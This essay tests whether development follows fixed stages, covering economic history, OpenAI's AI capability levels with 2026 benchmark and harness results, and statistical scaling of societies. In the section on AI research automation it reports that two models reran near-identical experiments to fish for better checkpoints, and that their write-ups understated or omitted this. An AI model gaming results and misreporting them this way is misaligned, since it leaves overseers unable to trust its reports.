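Gerschenkron thought that countries could industrialise without a missing prerequisite, and Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, explains how. People in a backward country can see what industry has done elsewhere. The contrast with stagnation at home creates political pressure, which leads people to build new institutions that do the job of the missing prerequisite. Germany was short of capital for industry, so large banks raised it and channelled it to firms. Russia was more backward still, and there the state took on this role, using harsher measures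 to hold down consumption and free resources for investment.

The substitute also changes what kind of industry a country develops. A latecomer can borrow the newest technology, so it tends to start with large plants and expensive machinery, and to make producers' goods such as machines before consumer goods. It relies less on farmers as customers. When growth comes, it is a spurt, faster than the leaders had managed. Germany and Russia both built heavy industry without first acquiring everything that Britain started with.

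Gerschenkron therefore dropped the claim that countries develop in a fixed order, but he still ranked them on one scale, their degree of backwardness, and used it to predict how much intervention each would need. He described European industrial history as "a unified, and yet graduated pattern".

The theory's weak point is that almost any institution that existed when growth began could be called a "substitute" afterwards, so no history could contradict it. Testing it requires specifying in advance what job needs doing and which institutions could do it. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking*, noted that economists had tested some of Gerschenkron's more measurable propositions but had not yet made his claim about institutions testable. Fishlow, a former student of Gerschenkron's, concedes that the theory does not adequately cover failed cases or who controls the state that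 intervenes. Even so, the German and Russian cases show that some of the British "prerequisites" weren't required.

### Marx's answer about Russia

The half-truth that Gerschenkron attacked came from *Capital*, and the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich had questioned Marx about it long before. In 1881 many Russian villages still held their land in common. Russian radicals disagreed about whether this village commune could become the basis of a socialist society or would have to give way to capitalism first. Zasulich wrote to Marx from Geneva to ask whether "every country of the world" had to go through all the phases of capitalist production.

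In *Marx-Zasulich Correspondence February/March 1881*, Marx replied on 8 March that he had "expressly restricted" the inevitability of capitalist development to Western Europe. He did so because capitalism there had replaced private property founded on the owner's own labour with private property that depended on wage labour. Russian peasants held land in common, which would first have to become private property, so *Capital* contained no argument for or against the survival of their commune. His separate study of Russia had convinced him that the commune could be the starting point for renewing Russian society, but only if the harmful influences attacking it were removed.

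The letter is good evidence of what Marx believed late in life, and strong evidence against reading him as a theorist of one path for all countries. It is not evidence that Russia could have skipped capitalism, because his suggestion was never tested. The state pushed industrialization hard in the 1890s, and the commune never got the protection that Marx thought it needed.

### When early developers change the path

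In Gerschenkron's account, latecomers have an advantage because they can borrow what others invented. Andre Gunder Frank, an economist who moved to Chile in the early 1960s, argued that most latecomers had lost far more than they gained. He became the best-known proponent of dependency theory, which holds that much of the world is poor because of its ties with richer economies.

In *The Development of Underdevelopment*, Frank (1966) argued that centuries of conquest and unequal trade had made poor countries underdeveloped, and that they were not at an early stage of development. The rich countries had once been undeveloped, he wrote, but never underdeveloped. Brazil was his clearest case. The Northeast, the mining interior of Minas Gerais and the North each boomed as an exporter, then declined when the market or their productivity fell. Frank argued that trade had reached these regions long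 ago and then moved elsewhere, although a visitor in the 1960s might have taken them for traditional societies that modern trade had not yet reached.

The Brazilian economist Celso Furtado writes, in a 1970 passage in Macmillan's *Modernization, Dependency, and Development*, that underdeveloped economies exist alongside developed ones and depend on them, and so "cannot retrace" their experience. Britain mechanized its cotton industry before any other country was selling cheap machine-made cloth, but India and Brazil later had to compete with British mills.

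The argument affects how strongly the case histories support the sequence. Ten countries that go through the same stages independently provide ten pieces of evidence, but if the first changes markets, technology and politics for the other nine, the ten histories are closer to a single long event. Rostow thought that intrusion by stronger powers had set off most modernization outside Britain, so he could hardly deny the connection, but he and Frank disagreed about its effects.

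Frank's stronger claim, that poor countries could now develop only by escaping most of these ties, has held up badly. BRICS Magazine's *Postindustrial False Start* credits export markets with South Korea's rapid industrialization. Manufacturing's share of Korean jobs rose from the low single digits in the 1950s to 28% in 1989, a change that took the early industrializers a century or longer. But Korea still isn't an independent case of development, since it relied on foreign customers who were already rich.

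### Fewer factory jobs and no landlines

As a country grows richer, manufacturing's share of jobs and output usually rises, peaks and then falls as services expand. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, found that in recent decades manufacturing in much of the developing world has peaked at a lower share and at much lower incomes than it did in the early industrializers. Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods largely avoided this, while Latin America was affected especially badly. In Brazil, manufacturing accounted for 12% of jobs in 1950 and only 15% in 1980, and the country later began to deindustrialize. Rodrik attributes these earlier, lower peaks to global competition and to machinery that replaces workers.

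In the 2016 journal version, Rodrik calls this decline premature in two senses: it comes earlier than the historical norm, and it may slow growth. Productivity in formal manufacturing tends to catch up with that of richer countries even where other conditions are poor, but productivity in the rest of the economy does not. A country that moves from farming to services early may therefore miss its easiest source of growth.

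Rodrik's finding contradicts only some versions of the claim that the stages come in a fixed order. Manufacturing in these countries still rises before it falls, as it did in Britain. But workers leave farms for shops and other services before industry becomes a large employer, so these economies never go through a recognizable industrial stage.

Telephones are a cleaner case of skipping a step, which development economists call leapfrogging. Around 2000, after more than a century of laying wire, the United States had nearly 70 fixed lines for every 100 people. Sub-Saharan Africa never reached two, but by the late 2010s it had about 80 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, according to government data collected by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Subscriptions overstate the number of users because many people have more than one SIM card, but not by nearly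 enough to explain the gap. Most households in the region that had a phone had never had a landline.

These countries skipped less than their households did, because phone towers need electricity and calls between cities still travel over cables or long-distance radio links. The equipment manufacturers also drew on decades of experience with fixed networks. Worldwide, mobile phones came after landlines, but each country didn't have to repeat the sequence because it could buy the finished technology. This example is consistent with a stage theory that describes only the worldwide order, but such a theory is much less useful to a latecomer deciding what to build.

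### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general explanation of such failures in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He distinguished laws, which state what happens at any time and place when certain conditions hold, from trends, which are movements that have gone on for a while in a particular place. Population growth, for example, is a trend that can last for centuries and then reverse within a decade. Popper had no objection to explaining trends, but he complained that believers in historical destiny projected them forward without asking what conditions sustained them and whether those conditions would last.

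Premature deindustrialization fits this diagnosis well. Industrial employment rose to high levels in the early industrializers while factories needed many workers and faced few cheap foreign rivals. Anyone who took that rise for a law would have expected Brazil to repeat it, but someone who had identified the conditions behind it could have predicted a lower peak once they changed. The spread of landlines likewise depended on the lack of a cheaper alternative.

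By this standard Marx's letter is better reasoned than most stage theory, because he names private property among the peasants as the condition that made the Western European path possible. Gerschenkron also states a condition, since his predictions depend on how backward a country is. His propositions have the form of laws, but he drew them from a few European countries in one period, so they may still describe only a trend.

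Popper's distinction between laws and trends is less helpful when a regularity hasn't failed yet, because a law and a long-lived trend produce the same records until conditions change. Adding conditions can also be a way to evade refutation. Peter Bauer and Charles Wilson, two of Rostow's early critics, complained in a review (summarized by Deaver) that Rostow kept adding variables and qualifications until his argument could cover almost any situation. They thought this made the theory impossible to refute and unable to explain anything.

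### The steps that do come first

Rostow did commit himself to two firm requirements for a take-off. At Konstanz, the economist Robert Solow asked him to state exactly what starting conditions and rules of behaviour a take-off needs. Rostow replied that "in one sense, the problem may not be soluble", because growth also depends on politics and on a supply of people willing to try new methods. But he said that a country must already have the minimum infrastructure needed for growth in one industry to spread to others, and that people must put the available new techniques to use.

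Rostow's requirement for infrastructure is plausible, although he never said how much was enough. A steelworks can't run until somebody can deliver ore and fuel to it. Habakkuk's evidence from England fits a weaker requirement, that a canal must come before the factory that depends on it but not necessarily before rapid growth begins. Builders can add canals and factories in turn for decades.

A strict order is most credible for techniques like these, where one step uses the product of another. A steam locomotive needs an engine and iron under any political arrangement, though a country can import all three. The order of institutions can vary more, because different institutions can do the same job, as the banks and the state did in raising capital. A whole society contains thousands of techniques and institutions at different points in their development, so there is little reason to expect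 them all to follow one sequence.

Case histories alone can't establish that a step was necessary. Even if every country on record had built railways before steelworks, they might have copied one another, or nobody might have tried the reverse. To say that the railway had to come first, a historian needs a further reason, such as that the ore was heavy and there was no other way to move it.

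## AI capabilities that arrived out of order

Economists checked Rostow's sequence by dating his stages in one country after another. The order of OpenAI's five levels can now be checked too, because companies have since built systems that do at least part of what levels 2, 3 and 4 describe. If the order is fixed, a model that qualifies as an innovator (level 4) should already qualify as an agent (level 3).

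### First appearance and mastery

The order looks fairly good when judged by when each kind of product first appeared. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2024 it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and in January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on people's behalf. In 2026 its models began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the AGI debate, reports that an OpenAI executive had announced as early as October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The company deleted the post after a mathematician pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print.

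The sequence fits only general-purpose systems. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a system that had discovered faster ways to multiply matrices of certain sizes but couldn't hold a conversation.

Dating a level by its first appearance is also lenient, since one clumsy prototype is enough to count the level as reached. People who hear that a company has reached level 4 will probably assume that its systems do level 3 work dependably, and in 2026 they would have been wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model that summer, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and says that loops can cover every link exactly twice in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed. The same model scored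 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of office work.

A defender of the list could reply that a model working through a long proof unattended is already an agent. Huxiu also reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access to Sol's successor, found that it could work on one job for several days, which is close to OpenAI's wording for level 3. On this reading, nothing arrived out of order. But level 3 then requires only that an agent can do some jobs lasting several days, so a company can't tell from the level whether the agent will process invoices correctly.

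### The scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released that successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and some technology executives said it marked the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores beside Sol's.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
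| Agents' Last Exam | complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | office processes | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard test software | learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI adapter | the same games | no figure | 99.9% |

A possible weakness of the mathematics score is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as the software company Vellum notes. But advance access to a test can't explain new theorems. For more than a decade, mathematicians knew only that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

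The OSWorld figure includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work offline, so the share of tasks Astra fully completed is probably lower.

Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, because each test's designers choose how hard to make it. A score of 41.4% on an office test could be excellent if the test were hard enough. Human standards give a better comparison. Few mathematicians could solve many of the FrontierMath problems. But when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, none met the group's standard for an employee. The six included newer versions of Astra and of its main rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable.

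OpenAI's table allows a more direct test of whether models acquire skills in the same order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat its Claude Opus 5 on FrontierMath, 87.8% to 73.2%, but lost on AutomationBench, 17.4% to 26.9%. If the order were the same for all models, the more advanced one should not trail on either test. Progress from one model to the next was also uneven. Between Sol and Astra, the AutomationBench score more than doubled, while the score on LifeSciBench, a biology test, rose from 59.9% to 60.3%.

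### Whether a level belongs to a model

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, puts a system into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out both, and plan its moves. The score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so finishing a game by blind trial and error earns little.

Astra has two scores because it was tested with two versions of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. OpenAI had found the same problem with Sol in July. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the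 history grew too long, so Sol repeatedly had to work out the game again. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected its launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the scores came from different harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 in the standard harness, but both nearly reached the maximum with the right software.

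The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, treats 62.7% as closer to the model's ability and 99.9% as the ability of a tuned system. That is reasonable, but the standard harness is also part of a system, and a model can't make a move without software around it. A level therefore applies to a particular combination of model, memory, tools and settings. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them clearly.

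This complicates the order test, because a missing ability may only reflect a poor harness. Sol's 7.8% looked very low for a model that could prove theorems, but part of the shortfall came from the software around it. Better software might raise the office scores too. For now, the order in which a company's systems acquire abilities depends partly on what its engineers build around the model.

### Two kinds of innovator

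Level 4 itself combines abilities that haven't arrived together. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each received a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the processors used to train AI, but no internet access.

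Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI accounted for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

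The model that solved a conjecture from the 1970s couldn't come close to matching one recent paper about training. Part of the reason may be that errors are quicker to detect in proofs than in training methods. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but a training method produces a score only after an expensive experiment, and the score varies by chance. Models seem to do even worse when the only check is someone's judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, added such tasks to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

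### How often a system must succeed

Whether a system has reached a level also depends on how often it must succeed. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, specifies a success rate. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five.

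Huxiu quotes horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. It presents them as evidence about Astra, but 12 hours matches the figure reported for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. For that model, asking for 80% reliability shortens the task about tenfold. METR's method explains why the drop can be so steep. It fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

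where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The two reported horizons imply a *b* of about 0.6, a gentle slope. On the same curve, the 90% horizon would be only about 18 minutes.

An agent can fail at some tasks shorter than its horizon and succeed at some longer ones. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

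The exact figures are also uncertain. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate at which horizons double hardly changes under other assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

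Horizons on a company's own work appear to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's results to September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data. The comparison is rough because the larger number is an extrapolation and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, METR expects agents to do worse on messy work than on its self-contained tasks.

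OpenAI's own statements show how much the required success rate matters. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's figures showed that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The two announcements are compatible if "able to" means "sometimes able to", but a manager deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it succeeds.

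### Shortcuts for later developers

Rostow meant his theory to guide latecomers, so it matters whether later AI developers have to repeat the path of earlier ones, and often they don't. For example, a developer can use distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model doesn't have to learn to produce them from scratch.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a smaller model did better on a mathematics competition when it skipped the stage through which the company's R1 model had learned. R1 had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards correct answers. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these models scored about 73% on the competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement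 learning instead scored 47%.

As with mobile phones in Africa, the shortcut depended on someone else having gone first. Even developers that follow the same order aren't independent cases, just as industrializing countries weren't. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all built chatbots before they released reasoning models within six months of o1. But they knew of OpenAI's result and of one another's, so their shared order is weak evidence that reasoners must follow chatbots.

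Published methods are also a shortcut, though a less complete one. The training data for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably included the SDPO paper, and Astra based its entry in Epoch AI's test on a partial copy of the method. Neither matched the original result. A company's engineers might well have matched it, but for AI agents working alone, exposure to the method was evidently not enough to reproduce the result.

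### Abilities that presuppose others

The best evidence for an order among AI capabilities comes from *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, in which Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online seller of computer parts. They sorted the failures into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping track of the facts, and common sense.

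Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels. When asked for customers in the gold loyalty tier, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for tickets from a customer whose ID was "gold". Some middling models planned well but couldn't adapt. They searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", got no results because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop didn't stock it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 got no results, it tried another search. The strongest models failed mostly at the last two levels. GPT-5 retrieved a message from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, but didn't recognize the request as a return. Even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

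Some of this pattern comes from how the tasks are built. A model that can't search the database never sees the parent's message, so nobody learns whether it would have understood. Ritchie and colleagues give this explanation for why weak models rarely failed for lack of common sense. Their results show which failure stops a model first, so a weak model might have better common sense than its record suggests. They also write that development is "not strictly linear", since the abilities overlap and improve in parallel, and even leading models sometimes make basic mistakes with tools.

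Steps within a task still depend on earlier ones. An agent must find a customer's order before it can judge what to do about it, just as a steelworks needs ore before it can make steel. But proving a theorem doesn't require updating a customer's record, so a model could do the first while often failing at work like the second.

OpenAI's sequence therefore holds only in part. General-purpose models could converse before they could reason at length, and they could reason at length before they proved notable theorems or ran long jobs on a computer. There is a good reason for extended reasoning to come before theorems and long jobs, since both require many connected steps of reasoning. The reason for conversation to come before reasoning is weaker, because developers built their reasoning models out of chatbots but AlphaTensor did not need conversational ability. There is no comparable reason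 for agents to come before innovators. They are better understood as two branches, and a model can get further on one than on the other.

Level 5, doing the work of an organization, probably does require dependable agents, because so much of an organization's work is routine. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. But as with Gerschenkron's banks, a substitute for dependable agents might work. If people or ordinary software paid the rent and handled leave requests, an AI system might run the rest of a business before it could do either job reliably.

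## Statistical tests of a single scale for societies

The Inca empire ruled millions of people in the Andes without writing or coins, while many Greek city-states had both but far fewer people. A single ranking of societies is arbitrary unless such mismatches are rare, and anthropologists have used statistics since the 1950s to measure how rare they are. Their results support stage theories better than economists' tests of Rostow's theory do.

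### Boas's objection

Franz Boas, a German-born American anthropologist, thought most such comparisons began with a mistaken assumption. In *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology* (1896), he argued that the same custom can have different histories, so its presence in distant places does not prove, as many of his colleagues thought, that people everywhere develop along one path. Peoples in many parts of the world, for example, belong to clans, each with a totem such as an animal. Navajo clans formed when independent groups joined together, but on the North Pacific coast, tribes split into clans as they grew. Masks also have several origins. Some people wore them to hide from the spirit of a disease, others to frighten spirits away or to commemorate the dead.

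Two societies with clans may therefore have little else in common. Anyone who ranks societies by their customs assumes that each custom marks the same point in the same development, which is what the ranking is supposed to prove. Boas believed that laws govern the growth of cultures, but he wanted anthropologists to trace how customs arose within small areas before comparing distant ones. He also insisted that historically connected cases don't count as independent evidence.

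His objection is hard to answer when a single trait marks a stage, as pottery did for Morgan, but it is weaker against a scale built from many traits. Two kingdoms may have appointed officials for different reasons, but if nearly every society with officials also has farming and trade, that pattern still needs an explanation.

### Counting the exceptions

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman devised a way to check whether questionnaire answers fit a single scale, and anthropologists later borrowed it. Traits form a perfect Guttman scale if every society that has one trait also has all the traits below it. A society's total then shows exactly which traits it has. Six invented societies come close to this:

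| Society | Trade | Farming | Social ranks | Full-time officials | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| E | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| F | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Society C has officials but no social ranks, and Society E has writing but no officials. Each would fit the scale if one of its entries were changed, so the table has two errors among its 30 entries. The coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the proportion of entries that are errors, here 1 − 2/30, or 0.93. By convention, researchers accept a scale if this figure is above 0.9.

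A figure of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the most common answer for each trait, without using the scale, would get 21 of the 30 entries right, or 0.70. The scale reduces the errors from nine to two, and that 78% reduction is a better measure of how much it explains.

Robert Carneiro, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, applied the method on a large scale. Murdock and Provost (1973), in *Measurement of Cultural Complexity*, describe how he recorded several hundred traits in 100 societies and ranked the societies by how many traits they had. Carneiro took the order of traits on the scale to be the order in which societies had evolved them. He never published the database. A Cultural Evolution Society (2024) conference abstract reports that researchers found it in the museum's archives. The version now online, D-PLACE's *Robert L. Carneiro's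 Dataset (6th edition)*, covers 618 practices in 72 societies.

Carneiro's inference from a ranking of traits to the order in which societies acquired them is reasonable if the ranking holds at all dates. If no society ever had writing without towns, then none can have acquired writing before towns. But anthropologists had described most of their cases in recent centuries, and earlier societies might have broken the pattern.

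Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) therefore used archaeological evidence in *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution*. They drew 20 societies at random from a catalogue of all known prehistoric traditions and checked them for eight traits, from trade up to writing. Only two of the 160 entries were out of place, which gives a coefficient of 0.988. A scale with so few traits can pass 0.9 by chance, so they built another with 15 traits and 289 societies. Its coefficient was 0.968, or about 140 errors among 4,335 entries. Guessing the most common answer for each trait would have produced about 1,260 errors.

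Peregrine and his colleagues also put the archaeological record of eight regions in date order, including Mesopotamia, the Nile valley, West Africa and highland Peru. In all eight, traits appeared mostly in the order of the scale. Inequality and reliance on farming tended to appear with settled life, and social classes, towns and states with metalworking. They suggested that these clusters of traits could be seen as the "stages" that most anthropologists had rejected.

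Some of this order is true by definition. The 15 traits include villages of more than 100 people and towns of more than 400, and no settlement can pass 400 without passing 100. Most pairs of traits, such as metalworking and writing, are not linked by definition.

Pottery is a more troublesome case because it is the lowest trait on the longer scale, yet in five of the eight regional histories people domesticated plants or animals before they made pots. This error occurs only eight times among the 289 societies, so it barely affects the coefficient. But all eight come from places where people probably invented farming independently. Many other societies may have got farming and pottery together from their neighbours. If so, they shouldn't count separately under Boas's rule. Counting only independent inventions might reverse the order of the two traits.

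### A family tree of chiefdoms

Scholars call this difficulty Galton's problem, after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. *Pulotu*, a paper on a database of Pacific religions, recommends one remedy, which is to work out how societies are related and include their shared ancestry in the analysis.

Currie, Greenhill and colleagues (2010), in *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia and the Pacific*, studied political complexity among speakers of Austronesian languages. These languages began spreading from Taiwan about 5,000 years ago, west as far as Madagascar and east across the Pacific. Their speakers have lived in everything from villages with no higher authority to the states of Java. They were the first people to reach much of the Pacific, so their history there is less complicated by earlier inhabitants.

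Languages that share more basic vocabulary probably separated more recently, so a computer can use these similarities to draw a family tree. According to Discover's *How Societies Slowly Rise—and Suddenly Fall*, the tree Currie and his colleagues used covered 84 societies. They classified each society by how many levels of authority it had above the local community: none (a leaderless society), one (a simple chiefdom), two (a complex chiefdom) or more (a state). If every society on a branch is a chiefdom, their common ancestor probably was too, because otherwise the same change must have happened many times.

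The researchers then compared six models of political change. For each model, a computer estimated how often the permitted changes happen and how well the model accounts for the political forms at the tips of the tree. It repeated this for many possible trees, since nobody knows the true one. Iredale's *Do societies evolve?* explains the models and their ranking.

| Model | How complexity can rise | How it can fall | Result |
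|---|---|---|---|
| Unilinear | one level at a time | one level at a time | best fit |
| Relaxed unilinear | one level at a time | by any number of levels | close second |
| Full | by any number of levels | by any number of levels | third, with some evidence against it |
| Rectilinear | one level at a time | never | no support in the more flexible analysis |
| Alternative trajectories | directly from leaderless to any other form | never | no support in the more flexible analysis |
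| Alternative trajectories, reversible | directly from leaderless to any other form | directly, without intermediate forms | no support in the more flexible analysis |

This is good evidence for the order claim, because both leading models rule out a direct change from leaderless villages to a state. It also counts against any theory of steady progress, because the models without decline did badly.

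The language tree alone doesn't establish that societies can fall several levels at once, because the model in which they both rise and fall one level at a time fitted slightly better. Popular accounts of the study often say that societies rise slowly and fall suddenly, and Jared Diamond, the author of *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, concluded that decline can take a society back several stages at once. This may well be true. *Societies evolve slowly, just like biological species* (2010), a PhysOrg news report, suggests that a whole society might collapse or a breakaway group might found a simpler colony elsewhere.

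Archaeology supports at least one of the reconstructions. Currie and his colleagues inferred that the speakers of Proto-Oceanic, the ancestor of many Pacific languages, had no authority above the local community. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* notes that archaeologists have found only small settlements from that period.

A language tree can mislead if chiefs copied institutions from neighbours who spoke distantly related languages. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reports that Pacific canoe designs, for example, do not follow lines of descent. Carneiro himself said he didn't know how anyone could infer political history from a tree of languages. The method is also hard to extend to the whole world. *Coevolution of religious and political authority in Austronesian societies* explains that most such studies keep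 to one language family because linguists have no agreed tree of all languages.

The Austronesian study also can't test comparability, because it measured only one attribute, levels of authority.

### The Seshat databank

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues tested several attributes together. They had built Seshat, a databank of past societies, with the help of historians and archaeologists. They chose three areas in each of ten world regions and recorded who controlled each area at every century mark, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. This gave them a sample of 414 polities, or independent political units, ranging from single villages to empires.

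For each polity, they recorded 51 variables and combined them into nine measures. Three measure size: total population, territory, and the population of the largest city. The other six cover hierarchical levels, government (such as professional judges and soldiers), infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, kinds of literature, and money.

They then used principal component analysis, which compresses many measures into a few scores. Some researchers also apply it to AI test results. On a graph of population against record-keeping, with one point per society, the points form a long, thin cloud if the two measures rise together. The first principal component is the line that runs along the cloud's length, and a society's place on that line is a weighted sum of its two measures. With nine measures the cloud has nine dimensions, but the method is the same. It finds the weights that spread the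 societies out as much as possible along the line, and calculates what share of all the variation lies along it.

If the nine measures were unrelated, the first component would capture only about a ninth of the variation, or 11%. If every pair had the same correlation *r*, the share would be

(1 + 8*r*)/9.

Turchin and his colleagues found that the first component explained 77.2% of the variance, as it would if every pair of measures had a correlation of about 0.74. The actual correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. They had expected two components, one for size and hierarchy and another for everything else, but all nine measures contributed about equally to the first component.

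They also tested whether the relationships hold in different parts of the world. They left out one region at a time, calculated how the measures relate in the other nine, and used the result to predict each measure for the omitted region. On their index of accuracy, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median across the nine measures was 0.91 for North America and about 0.7 for Africa, East Asia and Southwest Asia, but 0.53 for Europe and only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Turchin and his colleagues note that predictions were worst where they had few societies to test, and that small societies sometimes adopt money or writing from large neighbours without changing much else.

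The North American result is particularly impressive because the continent's early states developed independently of those in Europe and Asia. Boas could hardly have attributed the resemblance to borrowing, though he might still have objected to explaining all these states by the same cause. However, the result rests on only 11 societies.

### The dispute over Seshat

Critics have questioned Seshat's choice of features. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, point out that its nine measures would be expected to increase together. Turchin and his colleagues had argued that choosing features with a bias towards one civilization would have weakened the correlations and made them differ between regions. That answers a charge of Western bias well, but it doesn't show that other kinds of complexity follow the same scale.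 Turchin and his colleagues acknowledge that the Aranda of Australia have intricate rules about who may marry whom, but the nine measures don't include such rules.

A related suspicion is that the scale only measures size, since four of the nine measures concern size or hierarchy. The equal contributions count against this, because the variety of a society's literature is as closely tied to the first component as its population is. Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe (2018), in *History by the numbers?*, proposed adding population density. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Tosh et al*, answered that a small, simple society can be very dense if it has a rich food supply. This is a fair reason to leave density out of a measure of political organization. It also concedes that one ordinary feature of societies may not follow the scale. (Peregrine and his colleagues had included density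 in theirs, and the scale still fitted well.)

The number of dimensions may also depend on the sample. In 1997 the anthropologist Garry Chick found a second component using mostly small societies. Currie, Turchin and their colleagues replied that this component separates mobile foragers from farmers and has little to do with complex organization. But mobility is a large difference between societies, and Seshat contains relatively few cases that could reveal it. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that the databank consists largely of complex, settled societies.

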